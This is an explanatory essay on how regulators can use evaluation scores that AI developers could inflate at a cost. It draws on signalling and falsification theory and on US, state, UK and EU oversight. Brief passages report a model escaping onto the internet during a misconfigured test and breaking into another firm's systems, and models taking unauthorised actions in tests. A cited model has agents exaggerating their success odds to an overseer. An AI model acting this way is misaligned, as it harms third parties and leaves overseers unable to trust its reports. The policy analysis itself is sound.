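# Costly-to-fake evidence in the approval of AI deployments

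## What does a regulator take on trust when a developer reports its own scores?

Costly-to-fake evidence is information that someone can falsify, but only by giving something up. Economists study it within mechanism design, which deals with rules for people who hold private information. They ask how much a decision-maker can learn from such evidence when nobody checks it. The question matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, because much of what a government knows about a new model comes from the developer's own tests. No government has built an approval system for AI on the economists' results. Any conclusions about AI are applications of the theory, and they are only as good as the fit between its assumptions and the facts.

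### What the scores measure, and who decides how

An evaluation is a set of tasks plus a way of grading what a model does with them, and the score is the resulting number. A capability score measures what the model can do. For example, a model that breaks into 130 of 200 programs with known security holes scores 65%. A safety score measures how the model behaves. A model that turns down 985 of 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes scores 98.5%. A developer who wants approval would like the safety score to be high. Whether it wants a high hacking score depends on the audience, since a high score impresses customers but alarms regulators.

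Developers run most of these evaluations themselves before a release and pass some to contractors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a case in which a contractor called Irregular misconfigured a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, and the model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Governments also test models, and in the United States the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to it, according to the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In tests in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against real people and organisations.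 Nolan noted that the testers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. With the filters on, the same models might well have taken fewer or less serious unauthorised actions.

In that case a government tester chose the set-up. When a developer runs the test, the developer chooses it, including which version of the model to test. Engineers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so a score from March may describe something quite different from the product on sale in May. American officials have already run into this problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, they encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. The developer also chooses the prompts, the tools the model may use, and how much effort staff put into getting a good performance out of it.

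The number of attempts allowed per task can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it scores 20%. With ten attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt works, it scores 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer could truthfully report the first figure to look harmless or the second to look impressive.

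Finally, the developer chooses which results to publish. Repeated runs of the same test differ by chance. If the typical error of one run is 3 points and the developer publishes the best of five runs, the published score will exceed the average by about 3.5 points.

The *true score* is the score a model would get if the developer did nothing to distort it. *Faking* is any spending or effort that moves the submitted score away from the true one. Both definitions depend on a fixed procedure that settles the version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the reporting rule in advance. Without one, a range of true scores is defensible, and the developer can choose among them without any spending or effort. AI evaluation often lacks such a procedure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes a lack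 of rigorous science in AI evaluation and counts testing before deployment among the areas where outsiders know too little.

### Why a developer's word is not enough

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a new model is safe. Approving a safe model is worth 10 to the public, approving an unsafe one is worth -30, and refusing is worth 0. The developer knows whether the model is safe, but it gains 5 from approval either way.

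Without further evidence, the regulator refuses, because approval has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 and refusal has a payoff of 0. If it knew what the developer knows, it would approve only the safe models, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Approving every model that meets the standard and no others is the *ideal outcome* (economists say "first best").

Suppose the developer can send a letter declaring the model safe, and the letter costs the same whether it is true or false. If the regulator approved everyone who sent one, developers of unsafe models would send one too. A model with a letter would then still have a 60% chance of being safe, and the regulator would be back at −6.

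Cleverer wording does not help. If one letter gave a better chance of approval than another, every developer would send the better one, so all the letters in use must lead to the same chance of approval. The regulator will approve only if it puts the chance of safety at 75% or more, the point at which 10p equals 30(1 − p). Across all letters the chance of safety has to average 60%, so at least one letter in use falls short of 75% and is refused. Since every letter has the same chance of approval, all of them are refused. A regulator that starts from a 90% chance of safety approves everybody, including developers with unsafe deployments. It expects to gain 6, compared with 9 if it could approve only the safe deployments, and the letter again makes no difference.

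All this assumes that the developer wants approval whatever it knows. Real developers have something to lose from a disaster. If launching an unsafe model gained the company 5 but cost it 8 in lawsuits and lost customers, it would have no reason to hide the problem, and its report would be useful evidence. But when the harm falls mostly on other people, the company can still gain by hiding the problem. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks this is the situation now. He told the Associated Press, for *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that competition is driving developers to make unsafe decisions and that the public bears the consequences.

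The letter is an example of a *free statement*, a claim that is as easy to make when false as when true. Economists call it "cheap talk" or "soft information". *Hard evidence* is the other extreme, evidence that nobody can fake. If the developers of safe models held hard evidence, the regulator could largely solve the problem by approving whoever produced it and treating silence as a bad sign.

*Costly-to-fake evidence*, which papers on the subject call "semi-hard information", falls between the two. Most evaluation scores seem to belong here. To move a score away from its true value, a developer may have to spend staff time and computing power, persuade employees to keep quiet, and risk a fine. The *cost of faking* is everything the developer gives up in this way, including expected penalties. How far a given score is from a free statement is an empirical question, though, because a developer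 who can get the number it wants by changing ten attempts to one gives up almost nothing.

A regulator that doesn't know a developer's true score can use screening or verification. *Screening* means offering a set of options from which applicants with different private information will choose differently. Car insurers do this by offering a cheaper policy under which the driver pays the first part of any claim, which appeals to people who expect few accidents. *Verification* means that the regulator or an independent party observes the true score at least some of the time. It settles the cases that are checked, and the risk of being caught and penalized discourages faking in cases that might have been checked. The penalties in AI law therefore matter as much as the reporting duties.

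### The United States: a voluntary framework with an unpublished rulebook

Federal policy rests on Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In Section 3, President Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly had 90 days instead of 30, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).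 Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Here the developer hands over the model itself, so the government need not take anyone's score on trust for cyber capabilities. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer will also find it hard to train a model for the test. This is real verification, but it depends on the developer's consent, and the classified benchmarks cover only hacking. The order contains no penalty for misleading the reviewers, though a developer who knowingly lied to them about something material would still face the general federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. The order also attaches no consequence to staying out, which Arnold & Porter thought could leave agencies room to create incentives for joining.

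The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House then declined to disclose the framework's contents, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Outsiders know about it from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials presented the document at a meeting in early August and forbade anyone to scan or photograph it, so the companies were working largely from memory. Axios had reported in August that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, and during the 30 days the developer's own employees have only limited access to the model. In ARI's *Coalition Letter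 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, campaigners asked Trump to publish the text. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, discussed questions about it that outsiders could not answer.

On paper, no one can refuse deployment under this arrangement. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that in practice the government can. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. On 8 July, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch. The complaint comes from more than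 one political camp. Adam Thierer, who works on technology and innovation policy at R Street, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

There is little evidence for calling this a "system", only one forced withdrawal and one twelve-day delay that OpenAI agreed to. But these cases show developers that the government can keep a model off the market when it wants to, and a company that has seen this happen to a competitor will respond to the next request with that in mind. The United States has no *approval rule*, a published mapping from submitted scores to a probability of approval. The theory of costly-to-fake evidence generally starts from such a rule. A developer cannot work out how much a better score would improve its chance of approval, because the benchmark, the threshold and the framework are all secret.

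On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Axios noted in September that Congress had passed no law on how to report them.

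The first deadlines came on 3 December, when the six companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. An audit by someone the developer chooses and pays is also less independent than a regulator's own test.

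### California and New York: publish, and do not mislead

State law is closer to the example, in which the developer describes its own model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents.

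*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the design as one that trusts companies to devise their own practices and disclose the evidence, while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. The provisions for trust are more developed than those for verification. The statute does not require developers to submit models to state testers or hire auditors, so a false score is most likely to come to light through an employee, whom the law protects from retaliation, or through an incident. The study concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

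SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no state official can refuse a deployment.

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern after amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature. She signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. False statements and missing reports will carry penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will not license models either. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi.

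### Britain and the European Union

Britain tests AI models but has no approval step. Its AI Security Institute, a research body inside a government department, examines models that developers choose to share before release. It cannot block a launch, and there appears to be no penalty specific to misleading it. Its access also depends on the US government. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute their unreleased models, and dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A government that relies on voluntary access can lose it because of another country's decision, for reasons unrelated to the models.

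The EU has the strongest legal powers of the governments described here. Under the AI Act of 2024, the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (attempts to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show they comply. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model around the time of release, with their evaluation results and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

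The Commission can check these reports. Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers don't need official approval before launch, but these are the only powers in this group that explicitly let a regulator take a general-purpose model off the market because of its risks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers under Article 101 for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to its requests. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

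Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could use a false score to win a launch worth €50 million. The Californian maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if detection were certain, unless there were many violations or the damage to its reputation were large. The European maximum is €600 million, so the expected fine exceeds the gain once the chance of detection passes about 8%. That assumes the Commission would impose the full amount, which regulators rarely do. If the chance of detection is only 2%, the expected European fine is at most €12 million, and faking is profitable there too.

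## Why would a cost of faking make a claim believable?

The letter in the earlier example was useless because a developer with an unsafe model could send it as easily as anyone else. Suppose the regulator replaces it with a requirement that costs 3 to meet if the model is safe and 6 if it isn't. Approval is still worth 5 to every developer. A developer with a safe model therefore gains 2 by applying, while one with an unsafe model would lose 1 and so doesn't apply. The regulator can reach the ideal outcome by approving every applicant, without examining any models.

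All of this depends on the gap between 3 and 6. Not every burden produces such a gap, and some produce one in the wrong direction.

### Signals that cost the wrong people more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, made this argument about education. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell which applicants are which. Schooling in this model teaches nothing useful, but productive workers find it easier, so each unit costs them 0.5 and costs the others 1. If the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is productive, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1, getting 1.5 units raises a worker's pay by 1. That is worthwhile for a productive worker, who spends 0.75 on the schooling, but not for an unproductive one, who would spend 1.5. Only productive workers get the schooling, so the employer's belief turns out to be right. Any requirement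 between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups equally well.

The critical assumption is that the signal costs less for people who have more of the hidden quality. Economists usually call the precise version *single crossing*, which means that for each extra unit of the signal, an applicant with more of that quality needs a smaller reward to make up for the cost. If you plot the combinations of signal and reward that each type of applicant finds equally attractive, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once. Spence showed that if schooling cost both types the same, everyone would make the same choice, and employers could learn nothing about applicants from their education.

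But a difference in cost isn't always enough. Suppose people can only buy schooling in lumps of one or three units. Three units cost a productive worker 1.5, which is more than the pay rise, and one unit costs too little to set that worker apart. The regulator's requirement can fail in the same way. At half the size, it would cost the two kinds of developer 1.5 and 3, and everyone would apply, while at double the size it would cost them 6 and 12, and nobody would. So the regulator needs to know roughly what the requirement costs developers and what approval is worth to them, and developers have little reason to be candid about either.

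Signalling is also wasteful. Raising the requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 costs each productive worker another 0.4 without sorting workers any better. If the two groups are equally large, an employer with no signal would pay everyone 1.5. Every worker would prefer that, because unproductive workers get only 1 when schooling sorts them, and productive workers keep less than 1.5 after paying for schooling.

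A requirement can persist even when it doesn't help tell good candidates from bad ones. If employers in that same population assume that anyone with less than 0.4 units is unproductive, everyone will get 0.4 units, and employers will never see evidence that would change their minds. An AI safety test that every developer passes could last for years in the same way.

### Equal burdens and ordeals

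Spence's result about equal costs depends on both groups gaining the same amount from the higher wage. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) considers welfare applicants who gain different amounts. It uses the word *ordeal* for a pure loss that people must accept to qualify, such as a demeaning test or tedious paperwork. In its example, one applicant would get 100 units of benefit from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each deters the second applicant and leaves the first with 89.

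An equal burden on all developers can sort them by how much they value approval, which is a problem for a regulator who wants to sort them by safety. Suppose approval is worth 5 to the developer of a safe model but only 2 to the developer of an unsafe one, who expects to lose 3 in lawsuits after the launch. A fee of 3 then keeps out only the unsafe model. But if the unsafe model refuses fewer requests and attracts more customers, approval might be worth 7 to its developer. Any fee high enough to deter that developer would also deter the developer of the safe model, and a fee of 6 would admit only the unsafe model.

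Nichols and Zeckhauser add that an ordeal screens applicants better when it is less of a burden on those who would benefit most. Medicaid, the American health programme for people with low incomes, then refused to pay for some care outside hospital. Most people with serious illnesses would rather be in hospital, so the rule burdens them little but deters people with milder complaints. It also burdens some seriously ill people. President Reagan had to waive it for a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home. Another example is making welfare recipients do menial work for low pay, which is no great loss to someone with few alternatives but a nuisance for someone with a concealed income.

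These ordeals meet Spence's condition if the assumptions about who minds them are correct. Two large field studies found that such assumptions can easily be wrong.

### What happened when governments made applying harder

*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment run with the Indonesian government in 400 villages. The programme paid very poor households about $130 a year for six years. Officials used a test of about 30 easily observed things, such as the size of the house and whether the family owned a motorbike, to decide who qualified. In 200 randomly selected villages, officials listed households that might be poor, visited them and enrolled those that passed. In the other 200, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the test there, which cost them about $1.70 on average in time and money. Officials then visited most of those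 who had passed to check their answers, and rejected about a third of those they visited.

Poor households were much more likely to apply. About 61% applied at the 5th percentile of consumption, 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Beneficiaries in the application villages consumed about 20% less than those in villages where officials went looking for poor households. Among the poorest 5% of households, 16% received the money in the application villages, compared with 7% in the others. Applications helped the programme reach more of the people it was for, but it still missed 84% of them.

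The experiment gives little support to the obvious explanation, that the trip put richer people off because they value their time more. The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site, from an average of 0.27 km to 1.83 km. The shorter trip raised applications by about 15%, but they detected no difference in who applied. The estimate is imprecise, so a modest effect is possible. One reason they suggest for the lack of a difference is that better-off people can take the bus, so an extra kilometre may be less of a burden to them than to someone on foot.

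In a fitted model of the decision to apply, most of the sorting came from the asset test. A household in the middle of the range had only a 3.6% chance of getting the money if it applied. Many such households expected to fail, so a small burden was enough to stop them from applying. The burden worked because a reasonably good check followed it.

In the United States, *Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) found that making disability benefits harder to apply for disproportionately discouraged people who would have qualified. The Social Security Administration closed 118 local offices after 2000. These offices help people apply for the benefits but don't make the medical decisions. The paper compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later. After a closure, applications fell by 10%, but the number of people who ended up with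 benefits fell by 16%.

Applications fell by 34% among people with moderately severe conditions, whom officials typically turned down at first and accepted on appeal, but by only 5% among people who would never have qualified. They fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Longer drives explained 4% of the overall drop, and crowding at neighbouring offices explained 54%.

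Nichols and Zeckhauser had assumed that an ordeal takes time, which is worth more to people with high earnings. Deshpande and Li show that the same model gives the opposite result if the burden is mental effort, such as working out a complicated form without help. They estimate the social costs of the closures at 5.4 times the benefits. For the benefits to exceed the costs, society would have to consider only the most severely disabled deserving.

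The choice of burden therefore matters. Two screening devices can easily select different people from the same pool. In the model in *Equitable screening* (2024), for example, payments are a greater burden on the poor, while waiting is a greater burden on the rich. *Comparison of Screening Devices* (2023), by Akbarpour, Dworczak and Yang, examines when one wasteful device is better than another for a planner who wants to maximise social welfare, according to the summary in *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025).

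If a regulator doesn't know who finds a burden heavy, it may do best to impose none. *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) considers a regulator that knows how burdensome waiting is on average, but not how that burden varies with people's willingness to wait. To guard against the worst case, this regulator gives the good out at random and makes nobody queue. An AI regulator's problem is different because it can refuse everyone, and it should not approve dangerous models by lottery. But the result is still a reason against adding a burden merely in the hope that unsafe developers will mind it more.

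### A cost that grows with the lie

With lying costs, the regulator doesn't have to search for the right burden. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) studied a sender who knows its own quality and reports a number to a decision-maker. The sender wants to seem better than it is. Its cost is lowest when it reports the truth, and each further step away from the truth adds more cost than the last. In a simple version, the cost is k times the square of the distance between the report and the truth, where k measures how costly lying is.

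A developer whose true score is 90 pays nothing to submit 90. The same submission costs 100k for a developer with a true score of 80 and 900k for one with a true score of 60, because it is a bigger lie for a worse model and bigger lies cost more. Spence had to assume this difference in cost, but here it follows from the definition, without a test designed to be harder for worse models. Raising a submitted score m by one more point costs about 2k(m − t), where t is the true score, so the added cost falls as t rises.

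Kartik counts the work of faking, the risk of penalties, and many people's dislike of lying among the costs of faking. When the penalties come from random audits, that part of the cost exists only because somebody checks.

de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found some laboratory evidence that lying costs matter. They let people communicate by sending free messages, burning money, or both. Senders preferred the free messages. When their interests diverged further from the receiver's, the messages tended to lose their value, and senders with good news began burning money to back them up. Kartik's model of lying costs fitted the behaviour best. However, a company may not be as reluctant to lie as individual volunteers in a laboratory.

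Another advantage of lying costs over ordeals is that honest applicants may not have to pay anything. In Spence's model, effort is the only way to make quality visible. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) points out that a falsifiable signal is different, because it would show the truth under perfect oversight and effort only inflates it. Suppose safe models have a true score of 90, unsafe models have a true score of 70, faking costs 0.3 per point, and approval is worth 5 to a developer. If the regulator approves every model that scores 90 or above, a safe model passes without faking. The developer of an unsafe model would have to spend 6 to fake the missing 20 points, which is more than approval is worth, so it doesn't fake. The regulator gets its ideal outcome, and no one spends anything on faking.

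If faking costs only 0.2 per point, the unsafe model can reach a score of 90 at a cost of 4, so its developer will fake. The regulator would have to set a fixed bar just above 95 to keep it out. But then the developer of the safe model also has to fake 5 points, at a cost of 1. In Kartik's model, almost every sender exaggerates in this way. The receiver knows this and discounts the reports, so a sender who told the truth would seem worse than it is.

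Deterring false claims burdens better applicants less when each further step from the truth costs more than the last. *Mechanism Design under Costly Signaling* (Li and Qiu, 2023) gives an example in which two applicants compete for one item worth 1. Each has a true quality of either 0 or ½, with equal probability. Claims up to the truth are free, and a claim s above a true quality θ costs ½(s − θ)². An applicant of quality 0 has a ¼ chance of winning if it is honest and a ¾ chance if it passes for the better type, so faking is worth ½ to it. Requiring the better type to claim 1 removes that incentive, because the claim would also cost the weaker applicant ½. The same claim costs the better applicant only ⅛.

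One difficulty is that scores have a ceiling. If the scale in the 0.2 example stopped at 94, no bar could keep the unsafe model out and let the safe one in. In Kartik's model, some of the best senders bunch together on the highest reports however costly lying is, although the bunching fades away as the cost becomes very large. This could be a particular problem for safety scores. A model that already refuses 98.5% of harmful requests has only 1.5 points left to set it apart from an unsafe model with a faked score.

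A more basic problem is that a bigger distortion might not cost more. If a developer can change a score a lot just by changing the number of attempts, faking it costs almost nothing, and the score is little better as evidence than the developer's word.

### Which burdens would weigh less on a safer developer?

There is no AI approval system to observe, so we can only reason about how different burdens would sort developers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that delegate work to one another. Before trusting an agent with a job, the client gives it a task whose answer the client already knows. Passing costs more for an agent that lacks the ability, and overclaiming stops being worthwhile once this cost exceeds the gain. The argument is conceptual, and Mittal reports no new measurements. It also concerns ability, which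 is easier to demonstrate than safety, because an unsafe model may well behave safely during a test, while a weak model will struggle to solve a hard problem on demand.

A flat fee costs a developer the same whether or not its model is safe. A fee of $10 million would be trivial for a company with billions in revenue but could stop a careful small one from applying, much as the office closures deterred people who found the forms hard. A fee could still favour safer developers if liability made unsafe launches less profitable, or if the regulator tied the fee to test results.

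A waiting period lasts equally long for everyone, but its cost is mostly the revenue lost in the meantime. *Screening with tolls and damages* notes that waiting sorts people differently when the cost comes from receiving something late. For a developer, that cost rises with the gain from launching, so it is hard to see how delay alone could deter anyone. If a month's wait costs a tenth of the value of approval, a developer that would have gained 5 still gains 4.5, whether or not its model is safe. A wait such as the American framework's 30 days could still discourage a developer that expects testers to find something during it, but the deterrent would then be the testing.

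Human-subject trials are more promising. Researchers might compare how well volunteers plan a dangerous laboratory procedure with and without a model's help. The trial costs about the same for any model, so the cost alone is another burden that falls equally on safe and unsafe models, but a safer model is more likely to pass. Suppose a trial costs 1.5, and safe models pass 80% of the time and unsafe ones 20%. Before costs, applying is worth 4 with a safe model and only 1 with an unsafe one, so only the safe model's developer applies. This is the Indonesian mechanism again, and it works only if the result is honest. A developer that runs the trial itself can make its model look somewhat safer at little cost by recruiting less able volunteers. Hiding a large effect might require altering records and keeping staff quiet, so the cost of faking would also grow with the size of the lie.

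Long red-team exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave, could be any of the three kinds. If every model must undergo 1,000 hours of attacks, the burden is roughly the same for safer and less safe models. If the developer must fix every serious fault before the exercise can end, the burden is lighter for a safer model. At 0.2 per fault, a model with 10 faults costs 2 to get through and a model with 30 costs 6, which is more than approval is worth. If the developer reports a score from the exercise, lying costs also apply. But when developers test their own models, a diligent team finds more faults than a careless one and has to pay for more repairs, so the burden could be heavier for the safer developer.

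## What is the best approval rule when scores can be inflated at a cost?

In the examples so far, safe models had a true score of 90 and unsafe ones a true score of 70, so the regulator could look for a bar that only developers of safe models would find worth reaching. Real models differ by degree, so wherever the regulator sets its standard, some models will fall just short of it, and their developers will need only a little faking to make up the difference.

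*Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) derives the best approval rule when scores can be inflated at a cost. The paper is labelled "preliminary and incomplete", and Perez-Richet's website still listed it as a working paper in December 2025. But its solution for the simplest kind of faking cost agrees with a more general theorem in *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), which was published in Econometrica.

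### The approval model

Each model has a true score t, and the regulator's standard is 0. Approving a model is worth t to the regulator, so it gains 0.5 from approving a model at 0.5 and loses 2 from approving one at −2. Refusing is worth 0. A model is good if its true score is above 0 and bad if it is below. Approval is worth the same positive amount to every developer, and no money changes hands.

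A developer knows its model's true score, t, and can submit any score, a, on the scale. Moving the score from t to a costs |a − t|/γ, as a share of the value of approval. The gaming ability γ is how far a developer could move the score by spending the full value of approval. If approval is worth $50 million and faking costs $2 million a point, γ is 25 points.

The regulator knows γ and how true scores vary across developers, but not the true score of any particular AI model. It announces and commits to an approval rule before developers decide what to submit. Developers could also make statements about their models at no cost, but the best rule in this setting doesn't need them.

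Suppose true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 1. Two-thirds of the models are bad, and the average score is −0.5, so a regulator with no evidence would refuse every model and gain nothing. Ideally, it would approve only the good third and gain an average of 1/6 per applicant. The figures below apply the paper's formula for linear costs to this spread of scores.

### Why the bar is higher than the standard

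If γ = 0.8 and the regulator naively approves every submitted score of 0 or more, a developer whose true score is −0.5 can fake the missing half unit for 62.5% of the value of approval (0.5/0.8), so it does. So does every other developer with a true score between −0.8 and 0. As a result, 40% of the bad models are approved, and the regulator gets 36% of the ideal gain.

If the regulator sets the bar at b, every developer whose model has a true score above b − γ will seek approval, because reaching the bar costs them less than approval is worth. The regulator wants that cut-off to fall at 0, so it should set b = γ. When γ is 0.8, for example, the bar is 0.8. Every bad model then falls more than 0.8 units short, and its developer would have to spend more than approval is worth to close the gap. Developers of good models can reach the bar for less, so the regulator achieves the ideal outcome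 of approving every good model and no bad ones.

Most developers of good models have to fake too. A model with a true score of 0.4 deserves approval but falls short of the 0.8 bar, so its developer spends 0.4/0.8, or half the value of approval, to make up the difference. A developer whose model is right at the standard spends the full value of approval and gains nothing, while those with models above 0.8 spend nothing. On average, developers of good models spend 40% of the value of approval on faking.

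Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification", because it helps good models pass without helping bad ones. The regulator can't excuse good developers from falsifying. If it approved an honest score of 0.4, a developer whose true score is −0.3 could also submit 0.4, at a cost of 87.5% of the value of approval. The regulator can tell these two developers apart only by how high a score each is willing to submit.

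The bar also can't be higher than the top score. If the top score is 1, the regulator can set b = γ only if γ is at most 1, which means that faking from the standard to the top of the scale must cost at least what approval is worth. The same condition applies when the cost isn't linear. A regulator could apply it without knowing how common bad models are.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) finds the same logic in the oversight of AI agents. In its model, an agent reports how likely it is to succeed at a task, and an overseer uses the report to decide whether the agent may go ahead on its own. The agent also receives a payment for accuracy, and in the paper's running example it loses the square of any exaggeration. The overseer wants to approve agents with at least a 40% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent on the same scale. An agent at 40%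 can exaggerate by up to 0.3 before its loss exceeds the value of approval, since 0.3² = 0.09, so the overseer should approve reports of 70% or more. Agents between 40% and 70% will all report 70%, and the overseer will approve exactly those with at least a 40% chance of success. An important difference from a developer's safety score is that the overseer eventually sees whether the task succeeded, and the payment for accuracy depends on that outcome.

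### Why some bad models get a lottery ticket

When γ = 1.5, the scale is too short to keep out all the bad models. Even if the regulator requires a score of 1, the maximum, every developer above −0.5 can inflate its score enough to pass, so the regulator approves a quarter of the bad models.

The regulator can improve on this by offering some bad models a small chance of approval if their developers submit true scores. Suppose a model has a true score of −0.2. Faking a score of 1 costs its developer 1.2/1.5, or 80%, of the value of approval, which leaves a gain of 20% of that value. The developer would do equally well by submitting the true score if the regulator approved it with a 20% chance. The regulator would do much better, because it would approve this bad model one time in five instead of every time. The regulator cares only about the chance of approval, but the developer also cares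 about what it spends, so it will accept a much smaller chance if it doesn't have to pay for faking.

The full rule always approves a submitted score of 1. It approves a bad score t with probability 1 − (1 − t)/1.5, or zero where that is negative. This probability rises from zero at t = −0.5 to one-third just below the standard, and it averages about 4% over all bad models. Developers of good models inflate their scores to 1, at an average cost of 33% of the value of approval.

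Inflating the score by a smaller amount doesn't help either. A developer at −0.4 has about a 7% chance of approval if it is honest. Submitting −0.2 would raise that chance to 20%, but the faking would cost the equivalent of about 13 percentage points, leaving the developer no better off.

A cleverer rule can't keep these bad models out altogether and still approve all the good ones, as a short argument adapted from the 2022 paper shows. Take any rule whose highest chance of approval, p, goes to some score at or above the standard. No good model can have a better chance than p. A bad developer can always fake that score, so its payoff must be at least p minus the cost of faking, and its chance of approval can't be smaller than that. The regulator makes this cost as large as possible by putting the highest chance at the very top of the scale. The lottery rule does this, so for a given p it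 gives good models the highest possible chance of approval and bad models the lowest. The only thing left to choose is p.

### When faking is so cheap that good models fail too

At γ = 1.5, the regulator should keep p at 100%. Lowering it by one percentage point would reduce the approval chance of every model that has one by a point. These models lie between −0.5 and 1 and are good on average, so the regulator would be worse off.

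At γ = 4, a developer at the bottom of the scale could fake a score of 1 at a cost of 75% of the value of approval. To keep that developer honest with p at 100%, the regulator would have to approve its model a quarter of the time, and models just below the standard nearly three-quarters of the time. Half of the bad models would be approved, and the regulator would do worse than if it refused every model.

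The regulator therefore has to lower p. This also lowers the approval chances of models that honestly report lower scores, and the worst models are the first to lose any chance. Each cut helps the regulator as long as the models that still have a chance are bad on average. When p reaches 50%, only models with true scores between −1 and 1 still have a chance. Those scores average 0, so cutting p further would not help.

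At γ = 4, the regulator approves half the good models and about 6% of the bad ones. Because there are twice as many bad models as good ones, one approval in five goes to a bad model, compared with one in thirteen at γ = 1.5.

The general formula for linear costs needs two more quantities. Write T for the top of the scale, and t₀ for the true score above which models average exactly 0. In this example T is 1 and t₀ is −1. When γ is greater than T,

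- a good model gets approval with probability p = min{1, (T − t₀)/γ}, and
- a bad model with true score t gets approval with probability max{0, p − (T − t)/γ}.

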